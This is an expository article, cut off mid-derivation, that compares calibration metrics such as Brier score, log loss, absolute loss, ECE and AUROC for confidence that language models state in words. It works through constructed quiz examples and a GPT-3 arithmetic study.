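# Choosing a calibration metric for verbalised probabilities from language models

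## Stated confidence and the ways of scoring it

A calibration metric measures how closely stated probabilities match what happens. Weather forecasters have long used such metrics to check, for instance, whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Researchers now apply the same metrics to language models, because a model that is less confident in its wrong answers is more useful than an equally accurate one that is equally confident in all its answers. The common metrics can rank the same models differently, and the right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know and how the questions were chosen.

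A model's stated confidence is the probability, in words or digits, that it gives for its own answer being correct. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Australia and the probability that the answer is right, and the model outputs "Canberra" and "80%", its stated confidence is 80%. Many papers call this verbalised confidence or verbalised probability. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted models for their "best guess and the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)".

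When a model states 80% confidence, about four in five of all the answers to which it attaches 80% should be correct. A single answer therefore cannot confirm or refute the number. If a model says with 80% confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the correct answer does not by itself make 80% too low. The meaning of the number also depends on when the evaluator asks for it. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a number given before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will solve the problem, while a number given afterwards concerns one particular answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for the early number, which tells the model not to solve the problem and to output only "Confidence: X%".

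### Why evaluators ask instead of looking inside

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing at each step a probability for every token that could come next. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can multiply together those of the tokens in an answer and use the product as a rough measure of confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who proposed the term "verbalized probability" in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording. For example, "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability among them, so each can score low even when the model gives little probability to any other city.

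Evaluators of closed models often have to rely on stated confidence because the developer decides whether the programming interface returns token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google's Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but not at 3.1 Pro, which left OpenAI's GPT as the only one of the three families to supply them. Anthropic's own documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the relevant request field as "Ignored". Not all GPT models return them either. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message refusing the request for reasoning models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) records a similar refusal for a frontier model it calls Astra, and warns against treating a self-reported estimate as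 a substitute for a trained probability.

Stated confidence can still be the better signal. Tian and colleagues had no access to the internal probabilities of the closed models of 2023, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as an estimate of the model's probability. On trivia questions, asking GPT-3.5 for a number gave about half the calibration error of that estimate.

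Comparisons between token probabilities and stated confidence are fragile. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They held every answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this reversed which signal had the lower calibration error. A good result for token probabilities is therefore weak evidence about the same model's stated confidence.

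### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every confidence level p, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct a fraction p of the time. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. A model can have either property without the other.

Take ten answers, six correct and four wrong, and three sets of confidences that a model might have attached to them:

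- A graded reporter attaches 80% to five answers, four of them correct, and 40% to the other five, two of them correct.
- A constant reporter attaches 60%, its overall accuracy, to all ten.
- An inflated reporter keeps the graded reporter's ordering but writes 95% in place of 80%, and 85% in place of 40%.

The graded reporter is calibrated, since four of the five answers it gives 80% confidence are correct, as are two of the five it gives 40%. The constant reporter is also calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to double-check. The inflated reporter sorts the answers as well as the graded one but is badly overconfident. Its mean confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, a signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) of +30 points.

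The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the graded reporter, 12 pairs win, 10 tie and 2 lose, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. The inflated reporter also has an AUROC of 0.71, and the constant reporter has 0.5 because all its pairs tie.

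### Scores for single answers, errors for groups

Write p for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. One family of metrics scores each answer separately and then averages over the questions:

- Squared loss, or Brier score: (p − y)²
- Log loss: −ln(p) if the answer is correct, −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong
- Absolute loss: |p − y|

The other family first sorts the answers into groups by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, and compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence. With n answers in a group and N in all:

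- Expected calibration error (ECE): the sum over groups of (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|
- RMS calibration error: the square root of the sum over groups of (n/N) × (accuracy − mean confidence)²

Lower is better for all five, and the three reporters score as follows.

| | Graded | Constant | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.313 |
| Log loss | 0.587 | 0.673 | 0.922 |
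| Absolute loss | 0.400 | 0.480 | 0.400 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| RMS calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.335 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Squared loss and log loss rank the graded reporter first, the constant reporter second and the inflated reporter last. ECE and RMS calibration error give the graded and constant reporters the same score. Absolute loss gives the graded and inflated reporters the same score, because the inflated reporter's lower loss on the five answers that are mostly right cancels its higher loss on the five that are mostly wrong.

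People use "absolute error" for both the absolute loss on single answers and the absolute gap inside a group, which makes the two easy to confuse. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), for example, describes ECE as the "expected absolute difference" between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which a reader could mistake for absolute loss. The graded reporter has an absolute loss of 0.40 but an absolute gap of zero in both groups, because overshoots and undershoots within a group cancel before the absolute value is taken. Single answers have no such cancellation, so even a perfectly calibrated 80% has a loss of 0.2 when the answer is correct and 0.8 when it is wrong. The two quantities coincide when the answers within each group are all correct or all wrong, because then all the errors in a group run in the same direction. Tian and colleagues also use a loose name,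 describing their ECE as an average "(squared) error", which is closer to the RMS version.

Squared loss includes a group-level error. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, and it is subtracted from the score. For groups at 80% and 40% around a mean of 60%, it is 0.2², or 0.04. Calibration is the square of the RMS calibration error, provided that all answers in a group carry the same confidence. For the inflated reporter the total is 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.1125 = 0.3125, which is the squared loss in the table before rounding. We can't tell from the Brier score alone whether a lower value comes from better calibration, higher resolution or an easier set of questions.

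### Proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, worried about forecasters who hedge by writing down whatever will score well instead of what they expect. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed squared loss as a remedy. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the value of the formula above. The paper also includes an early version of the group comparison, a table of 85 rain forecasts grouped by forecast probability. It rained no more than half the time in any group, even the one with forecasts of 80% and above. Brier added that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies would not be enough to show how useful the forecasts were, since forecasts near 0 or 1 tend to be the most useful.

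A score that gives no incentive to hedge is now called a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Squared loss is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a loss of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q. Log loss is strictly proper too, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Absolute loss is not proper, because its expected value is lowest at a report of 0 or 1 unless q is one half. ECE does not fit the definition either,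 because a model with some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones can ignore that ability, report its average accuracy for every answer and still score zero.

Requiring a proper scoring rule narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel stress. Squared and log loss differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99.9% confidence has a squared loss of just under 1 and a log loss of 6.9. One such answer in ten would therefore add about 0.69 to the average log loss, which is more than the graded reporter's average over its whole quiz.

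### What evaluators report in 2026

Most recent papers on the subject report ECE, Brier score and AUROC together rather than choosing one. *EpiCaR* does so for models trained to reason, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) for the automated marking of student work, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* for forecasting. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a variant of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of answers, because ECE changes with the choice of bins.

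Finlay and colleagues justify the combination by pointing to the constant reporter, which looks well calibrated but does not indicate which answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in practice. The study trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a reward that included negative squared loss. ECE fell during training, which on its own would have suggested success, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted its reports among a few values it used often, without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones.

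Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that a method of obtaining confidence can do well on both calibration and discrimination and still fail when the prompt is reworded. Developers publish little about any of these properties. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figure in any of them.

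### Adversarially chosen questions

Every metric above except AUROC compares confidence with outcomes on a set of questions, and AUROC also depends on which questions are in the set. To build a representative set, an evaluator draws questions at random from a defined domain and doesn't remove any for being easy or hard. Many well-known sets are instead adversarial, a term that covers three different procedures.

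TruthfulQA is the standard example of a question set written to trick the answerer. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions. Tian and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the same prompt on ordinary trivia and on TruthfulQA, and its ECE rose from 0.024 on trivia to 0.350 on TruthfulQA. When GPT-4 was given a list of verbal expressions to choose from, it picked markedly less confident ones on TruthfulQA, but the adjustment was far too small.

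A benchmark builder can also run some models on a large set of questions and keep the ones they got wrong. The questions need not contain any trick. Suppose a calibrated model states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 80 right. If the builder keeps only the 20 it got wrong, the model's accuracy on them is zero and its signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) is +80 points. If the builder filters with other models instead, the distortion depends on how much their mistakes overlap with those of the tested model.

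Finally, an opponent can set the questions in sequence and see each report before making the next move. Much of the mathematical theory of forecasting is about this setting. In its harshest form, the opponent controls the outcomes and makes the event fail whenever the forecast is 50% or more and happen whenever it is less, so every forecast misses by at least 50 points. A quiz-setter can't change the facts, but one who sees each stated confidence can keep returning to the topics on which the model is most confidently wrong. A fixed list of questions, however tricky, is not adversarial in this sense, because the model's reports can't affect what comes next.

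## A 100-question quiz scored by squared, log and absolute loss

In the ten-answer example, absolute loss gave a calibrated reporter and a badly overconfident one the same score. On other quizzes it ranks the overconfident one first. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 easy ones each answer has a 90% chance of being right, and on 50 hard ones a 60% chance, so the model should get about 75 right. Four reporters give these same answers and differ only in their confidence:

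- The honest reporter states 90% on the easy questions and 60% on the hard ones.
- The constant reporter states 75% on everything.
- The overconfident reporter states 99% on the easy questions and 80% on the hard ones.
- The certain reporter states 100% on everything.

| Expected score (lower is better) | Squared loss | Log loss | Absolute loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0.33 | 0 |
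| Constant | 0.1875 | 0.562 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.189 | 0.624 | 0.274 | 0.145 |
| Certain | 0.25 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Squared and log loss both rank the honest reporter first and the certain one last. Absolute loss ranks the certain reporter first, the overconfident one second and the honest one third.

These figures are calculated from the true chances, and luck would change them in any single run of the quiz. Luck alone would give the honest reporter an average ECE of about 0.04. It would give the constant reporter about 0.03, because luck averages out more over one group of 100 answers than over two groups of 50.

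The honest reporter's squared loss of 0.165 is the lowest anyone can expect knowing only the chances. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a perfect model scores 0 as its first misconception. A model scores 0 only if it gives every answer a probability of 0% or 100% and is never wrong. This minimum also depends on the questions. The honest reporter's expected loss is 0.09 on the easy half and 0.24 on the hard half, though it is equally honest on both. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases.

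The constant reporter has zero calibration error because all its answers fall into one group, where the stated probability and the accuracy are both 75%. Its equivalent in weather forecasting is the climatological forecast, which gives the long-run frequency of rain every day. Gneiting and Raftery describe such forecasts as calibrated by construction but often lacking sharpness, meaning that the probabilities aren't concentrated near 0 and 1. ECE doesn't measure sharpness, but squared loss penalises the lack of it. The constant reporter's extra loss of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the amount by which it misses the true chance on every question.

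A low squared loss doesn't guarantee good calibration either, although the LessWrong reference page *Scoring Rules* equates a lower Brier score with better calibration. A fifth reporter states 99% on the easy questions and 75% on the hard ones. Its squared loss is 0.180, lower than the constant reporter's 0.1875, but its ECE is 0.12, while the constant reporter's is zero. Its loss is lower because the benefit of separating easy questions from hard ones outweighs the penalty for overconfidence.

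### Why absolute loss ranks certainty first

From here on, let p be the true chance that an answer is right and r the confidence that the reporter states. With chance p the answer is right and the absolute loss is 1 − r. Otherwise the loss is r. The expected absolute loss is therefore

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p).

This is linear in r, so reporting r instead of p changes the expected loss by (r − p)(1 − 2p). When p is above one half, the second factor is negative, so any overstatement lowers the expected loss. The overconfident reporter's expected loss falls by 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072 on each easy question and by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 on each hard one. The average reduction is 0.056, the difference between 0.33 and 0.274 in the table.

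The expected squared loss is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², so it grows as r moves away from p in either direction.

When an answer's chance of being right is below one half, raising the reported probability increases the expected absolute loss instead of reducing it. Suppose the chances are 10% and 40% instead of 90% and 60%. An honest reporter again has an expected absolute loss of 0.33, but one that adds 20 points to every report now has 0.43, and one that states 100% on every answer has 0.75. Absolute loss now rewards underconfidence, and the best possible score, 0.25, goes to a reporter that states 0% on every answer, including those with a 40% chance of being right.

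Most real quizzes mix questions that a model will probably get right with questions that it will probably get wrong. If the model adds the same amount d to every reported probability, its expected absolute loss changes by d × (1 − 2 × overall accuracy), so overstating lowers the loss if the model gets more than half the questions right. The same overstatement can therefore improve the model's score on ordinary trivia and worsen it on a benchmark such as Humanity's Last Exam, whose builders kept questions that models had failed.

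Because the expected loss is a straight line, its lowest point is always at one end, 0 or 1. More generally, the mean of a quantity minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. If we code a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is p, but the median is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when it is below. A model therefore minimises its expected absolute loss by reporting the more likely outcome instead of its probability. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, accordingly treat absolute loss as a loss for classification.

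Buja and colleagues also consider other powers of the gap between report and outcome, and show that only the square is proper. Powers above two reward underconfidence, and powers between one and two reward overconfidence. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, the best report is 75% under the cubed gap and about 99% under the gap raised to the power 1.5.

Absolute distance would still be a sensible measure of error if an evaluator knew the true chance p for each answer and could average |r − p|. Usually, though, the evaluator can observe only the outcome y, and so can calculate only |r − y|. Buja and colleagues distinguish between these two distances, and the expected value of |r − y| is not |r − p|.

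*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example in which absolute loss favours probabilities that cannot all be right. Someone will draw one ball from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of one third has a total absolute loss of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn, made up of 2/3 for the colour drawn and 1/3 for each of the others. A forecaster who gives each colour a probability of zero has a total loss of 1, even though one of the three colours is certain to be drawn. Under squared loss the first forecaster does better, with a total of 2/3 against 1.

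### What absolute loss adds to squared loss

A simple identity connects the two losses on every single answer. If the answer is right, the absolute loss is 1 − r and the squared loss is (1 − r)². If it is wrong, they are r and r². In both cases the difference is r(1 − r). So, on any set of answers,

absolute loss = squared loss + average of r(1 − r).

The added term doesn't depend on the outcomes. It is zero for reports of 0% and 100% and largest at 50%, so absolute loss is squared loss plus a penalty for expressing doubt. In the quiz this penalty is 0.165 for the honest reporter, about 0.085 for the overconfident one and zero for the certain one. Avoiding the penalty more than offsets the certain reporter's higher squared loss.

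When a reporter is calibrated, answers given with confidence r are correct a fraction r of the time. Their average squared loss is therefore r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r), and their average absolute loss is twice that, 2r(1 − r). The table shows this for the honest reporter (0.165 squared, 0.33 absolute) and the constant one (0.1875 and 0.375). Squared and absolute loss therefore rank calibrated reporters in the same order. The rankings can differ when at least one reporter is miscalibrated, and an evaluator who already knew that every reporter was calibrated would have little reason to measure calibration.

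### The arguments for absolute loss

Absolute loss is easy to interpret because one minus the loss is the average probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so a loss of 0.25 means an average of 75%. Squared loss has no such simple interpretation. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a version of this average probability, called the linear score, for forecasts of continuous quantities and find it improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

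In the quiz, the certain reporter is exactly right on about 75 answers and as wrong as possible on the other 25. Reading its loss of 0.25 as a typical error of 25 points is therefore misleading, because it is never off by that amount. The honest reporter has a loss of 0.33 even though its confidence contains no error.

Evaluators can get readable numbers and keep the ranking by squared loss. The square root of the average squared loss is on the same scale as the probabilities, and it is 0.41 for the honest reporter and 0.50 for the certain one. Taking the root of each answer's loss before averaging would give absolute loss again. Evaluators can also use a skill score, which compares a forecaster with a reference such as the constant reporter. The honest reporter's squared loss is 12% lower than the constant reporter's, the overconfident one's is about 1% higher and the certain one's is 33%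 higher. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier score, though, they cite a result that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

The other argument for absolute loss, that it limits the influence of outliers, suits measurements such as house prices better than quiz answers. One mistyped price can dominate an average of squares, but confidence and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, so no answer can have a squared or absolute loss above 1. In the quiz, the largest gaps come from wrong answers given with high confidence rather than from recording errors, and those are the answers an evaluator most wants to find.

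Absolute loss gives more weight to small misses than squared loss does. The honest reporter's 100 answers have a total absolute loss of 33, and half of it comes from right answers. The 30 right answers on hard questions contribute 12, because each has a confidence of 60% and misses by 0.4. Under squared loss, right answers contribute 5.25 of a total of 16.5, or about a third. Absolute loss therefore penalises the honest reporter heavily for doubting answers that turned out right, even though 60% was the correct confidence on the hard questions.

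### Squared loss and log loss

Squared and log loss put the four reporters in the same order but with different gaps between them. The constant and overconfident reporters are almost level on squared loss, at 0.1875 and 0.189, but clearly apart on log loss, at 0.562 and 0.624. A small change is enough to make the two rules rank reporters differently. The fifth reporter, with 99% and 75%, does better than the constant reporter on squared loss but worse on log loss, at 0.598 compared with 0.562.

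*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) explains much of the difference. If one report is too high and another is too low by the same amount, their expected squared loss is equal, but expected log loss is lower for the report nearer 50%, unless the true chance is exactly 50%. With a true chance of 90%, for example, reports of 81% and 99% are both off by 9 points and have the same expected squared loss. Compared with a report of 90%, expected log loss is 0.03 higher for the 81% report and 0.14 higher for the 99% report.

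The asymmetry is also strong for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares squared and log loss for an event with a true chance of one in a thousand. Forecasts of 0.0001 and 0.0019 both miss by 0.0009, so they have the same expected squared loss, but the extra log loss of the lower forecast is about five times that of the higher one. The same arithmetic applies to a model whose answers are right 999 times in a thousand.

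Squared loss on one answer can never exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. If a reporter raises its confidence in a wrong answer from 99% to 99.9%, its squared loss rises from 0.980 to 0.998 and its log loss from 4.6 to 6.9. If the overconfident reporter went from 99% to 99.9% on all 50 easy questions, its average squared loss would rise by less than 0.001 and its average log loss by 0.11. An evaluator will therefore learn almost nothing from squared loss about whether a model can distinguish an error rate of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

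A wrong answer stated with 100% confidence has infinite log loss, and *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes this problem for forecasts of both 0 and 1. One such mistake makes the average over the whole quiz infinite, however good the other 99 answers are. Evaluators usually avoid this by clipping, or replacing 100% with a slightly lower number and 0% with a slightly higher one before scoring. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) gives the need for such adjustments as a reason for using the Brier score, since human forecasters in its data often stated 0 or 1.

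Clipping makes log loss depend on the limit the evaluator picks. The certain reporter's log loss is 1.16 with clipping at 99% and 1.73 at 99.9%, and each further nine adds about 0.58. The choice of limit can change a ranking. A model that claims certainty on everything and is wrong once in 100 answers has a log loss of 0.056 with clipping at 99% and 0.138 at 99.9999%. A calibrated model that always states 97% and is wrong three times in 100 has a log loss of 0.135, so it ranks behind the certain model at the first limit and ahead of it at the second. A published log loss for models that sometimes state 100% is hard to interpret without the clipping limit.

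Some meteorologists see the severity of log loss as a virtue. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score picks the intuitively worse of two forecasts in simple cases, and that a score based on the probability given to the observed data punishes forecasts of 0 and 1 appropriately. It recommends giving up the Brier score. But intuitions about which forecast is better often depend on how someone would use it, and that dependence can be stated precisely.

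### Scores as sums over decisions

Suppose a user receives an answer that has probability p of being right and must decide whether to rely on it or check it. Relying on a wrong answer costs $100. A check costs less and always reveals the truth. If a check costs $15, the user should rely on the answer when the expected cost, $100 × (1 − p), is below $15, which means when p is above 0.85. Each ratio of the two costs gives a threshold c, which is lower when checking is more expensive relative to a mistake.

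Some of the cost is unavoidable, because even a perfectly informed user would pay to check the wrong answers. Levinstein subtracts such costs in an example about carrying an umbrella, since no forecast can affect them. The quiz user can avoid two kinds of cost. Relying on a wrong answer wastes $100 × c, which is the cost of the mistake minus the cost of the check that would have caught it. Checking a right answer wastes the cost of the check, $100 × (1 − c). If users rely on an answer when its stated confidence is above their threshold, the expected avoidable costs over the whole quiz are as follows.

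| Cost of a check | Threshold c | Honest | Constant | Overconfident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.50 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $30 | 0.70 | $1,250 | $1,750 | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| $15 | 0.85 | $875 | $1,125 | $875 | $2,125 |
| $5 | 0.95 | $375 | $375 | $625 | $2,375 |

No reporter beats the honest one in any row, though some match it. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the loss at a single threshold as proper but not strictly proper, because it is the same for any two reports on the same side of the threshold. Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold of one half, where all four reporters tie. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the metrics in 2,610 papers from 2024. They found that accuracy was still the most common metric for yes/no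 classifiers at two of the three machine-learning conferences they surveyed, while fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss.

An evaluator who doesn't know the user's threshold can add up the costs over all thresholds, counting each equally. Costs here are in units of $100. If an answer with confidence r is right, a user with threshold c between r and 1 checks it needlessly and wastes 1 − c. The total is the integral of 1 − c from r to 1, which is (1 − r)²/2. If the answer is wrong, a user with threshold c between 0 and r relies on it and wastes c. The total is then the integral of c from 0 to r, which is r²/2. Both totals are half the squared loss. Flores and colleagues omit the factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings.

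For log loss, each threshold gets the weight 1/(c(1 − c)). The waste on a right answer becomes (1 − c)/(c(1 − c)), or 1/c, and its integral from r to 1 is −ln(r). The waste on a wrong answer becomes 1/(1 − c), and its integral from 0 to r is −ln(1 − r). The weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 11 at 0.9 and 101 at 0.99, so log loss gives great weight to users for whom one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Log loss has no upper limit because the weight grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1.

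Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that the same method covers all proper scoring rules. In Gneiting and Raftery's restatement, subject to some technical conditions, a score is proper exactly when it is a sum of this kind with non-negative weights, and strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has some weight. The cost table shows why any such sum is proper. The honest report is at least as good as any other at every threshold, so it is at least as good in any weighted sum. Choosing between squared and log loss therefore means deciding which thresholds, and so which decisions, matter most. Buja and colleagues describe a family of weights that includes both, so an evaluator can also choose something in between.

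The near-tie between the constant and overconfident reporters on squared loss comes from this averaging. The constant reporter is better for users with thresholds between 0.75 and 0.8 and between 0.9 and 0.99. The overconfident one is better between 0.8 and 0.9, where its reports lead to the same decisions as honest ones. Elsewhere they tie. Squared loss weights all thresholds equally, so these advantages nearly cancel. Log loss gives more weight to the thresholds above 0.9, where the overconfident reporter leads users to rely on easy answers they should have checked.

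Absolute loss, which isn't a weighted sum of this kind, corresponds to unusual users who pick their thresholds at random, without regard to how bad each kind of mistake would be for them. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) shows that it is proportional to these users' expected loss. Such a user relies on a 60% answer 60% of the time and checks it otherwise. Replacing 60% with 100% helps this user, because when answers are more often right than wrong, relying on all of them is better than relying on a random 60%. Users who set their thresholds by how bad each kind of mistake would be get no such benefit from inflated reports.

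Some users rank answers by confidence instead of comparing each confidence with a threshold. Someone with time to check 50 of the 100 answers needs to know only which 50 are the most doubtful. The honest and overconfident reporters identify the same hard questions and have the same AUROC, 0.70. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example with two classifiers, where the user ranks the cases by score and lets the relative costs of the two kinds of mistake set the proportion classified as positive. In this case, the classifier with the worse Brier score (0.328 against 0.231) has the lower expected cost (0.188 against 0.248). A proper scoring rule also reflects absolute levels of confidence, which users who rely on the ranking alone don't use.

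When users do act on thresholds, the evaluator often knows roughly what they are. Levinstein gives the example of someone buying insurance against their house burning down within a year. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance matters a great deal to them, which is a reason to use something like log loss, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect. Log loss therefore suits small probabilities but not extremely small ones. In medicine, the Brier score has been similarly criticised for averaging over thresholds no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of squared and log loss that cover only a chosen range of thresholds. In the quiz, a range from 0.8 to 0.9 would make the overconfident reporter tie with the honest one and beat the constant one. A range from 0.9 to 0.99 would make the constant reporter tie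 with the honest one instead.

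## CalibratedMath: squared error and binned error disagree about the same model

In the constructed quiz, every answer's chance of being right was known. An evaluator of a real model sees only which answers were right, and has to group them to estimate calibration. The result can then depend heavily on the metric, as it did in an early study of stated confidence. In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its own arithmetic answers. On one set of test questions, the trained model beat a constant reporter on both squared loss and calibration error. On another set, the two tied on squared loss, but the trained model had more than twice the constant reporter's calibration error.

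### Training GPT-3 to state a confidence

The study's question set, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of task, from addition and rounding to naming any prime number below 100. The researchers split each task into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format. Some sub-tasks were much harder for GPT-3 than others, so a model that always stated the same confidence would be poorly calibrated on many of them.

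To fine-tune GPT-3, the researchers set the target confidence for each answer to GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task. If GPT-3 got 44% of the questions in a sub-task right, they labelled every answer in that sub-task "44%", whether it was right or wrong.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these labels are crude. The correct answer "10 × 10 = 100" might have a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong. A better forecast can also score worse against the labels. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions in a sub-task right, both answers are labelled 50%. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a squared loss of zero against the actual outcomes, but it misses both labels by 50 points. The researchers therefore stopped training after about 2,700 of some 10,000 examples, when the squared loss against actual outcomes stopped falling.

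All the training examples came from tasks related to addition and subtraction. The researchers tested the model on two other groups of tasks. "Multiply-divide" covers multiplication, division, remainders, percentages and fractions, and was somewhat harder for GPT-3 than the training tasks. "Multi-answer" contains questions with several correct answers, like the one about primes, and was much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% on the training tasks. The researchers kept GPT-3's original answers throughout, so the scores reflect only changes in confidence.

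### Results on the two metrics

The study's mean squared error is the squared loss used so far. Its other metric, mean absolute deviation (MAD), is a binned calibration error. The evaluator sorts the answers by stated confidence, divides them into bins with the same number of answers in each, and averages the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence over the bins. Despite its name, MAD is not absolute loss. Lin and colleagues note that MAD is "not a proper scoring rule", and use it as a simple summary of their calibration curves. They also note that smaller models were so bad at arithmetic that they would have looked reasonably calibrated if they had answered "0%" every time.

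The paper compared the trained model with three alternatives. The first was the token probability of GPT-3's answer, with no extra training. The second was the probability of the word "True" after the answer, from a version of GPT-3 trained to predict which answers were right. The third was a constant baseline, which gave every answer the same confidence, chosen to score best on the training questions. The figures below are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

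| | Squared loss: Multi-answer | Squared loss: Multiply-divide | MAD: Multi-answer | MAD: Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |
| Token probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Trained probability of "True" | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |

On Multi-answer, stated confidence is clearly best on both metrics. On Multiply-divide, it is last on both, only just behind the constant baseline on squared loss but far behind it on MAD. There are six pairwise comparisons between methods for each group of questions, and in 4 of the 12 the better method depends on the metric. For example, on Multiply-divide the token probability does better than the constant baseline on squared loss but worse on MAD.

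In two further experiments in the study, stated confidence beat the constant baseline on squared loss but did worse than it on MAD. In the first, GPT-3 learned to choose among five labels instead of writing a percentage. On Multiply-divide, it scored 12.7 against the baseline's 15.3 on squared loss, and 10.6 against 8.5 on MAD. In the second, the researchers trained the model to state percentages on Multiply-divide and tested it on the two remaining groups, and the same split appeared in both.

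### Murphy's decomposition

The split of the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, which the ten-answer example used, explains these reversals. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, attributes it to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives it step by step. Take a group of answers that all have stated confidence r and of which a fraction a are right. Their average squared loss is

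a(1 − r)² + (1 − a)r² = (r − a)² + a(1 − a).

If A is the overall accuracy, the average of a(1 − a) over all the answers equals A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)². Therefore

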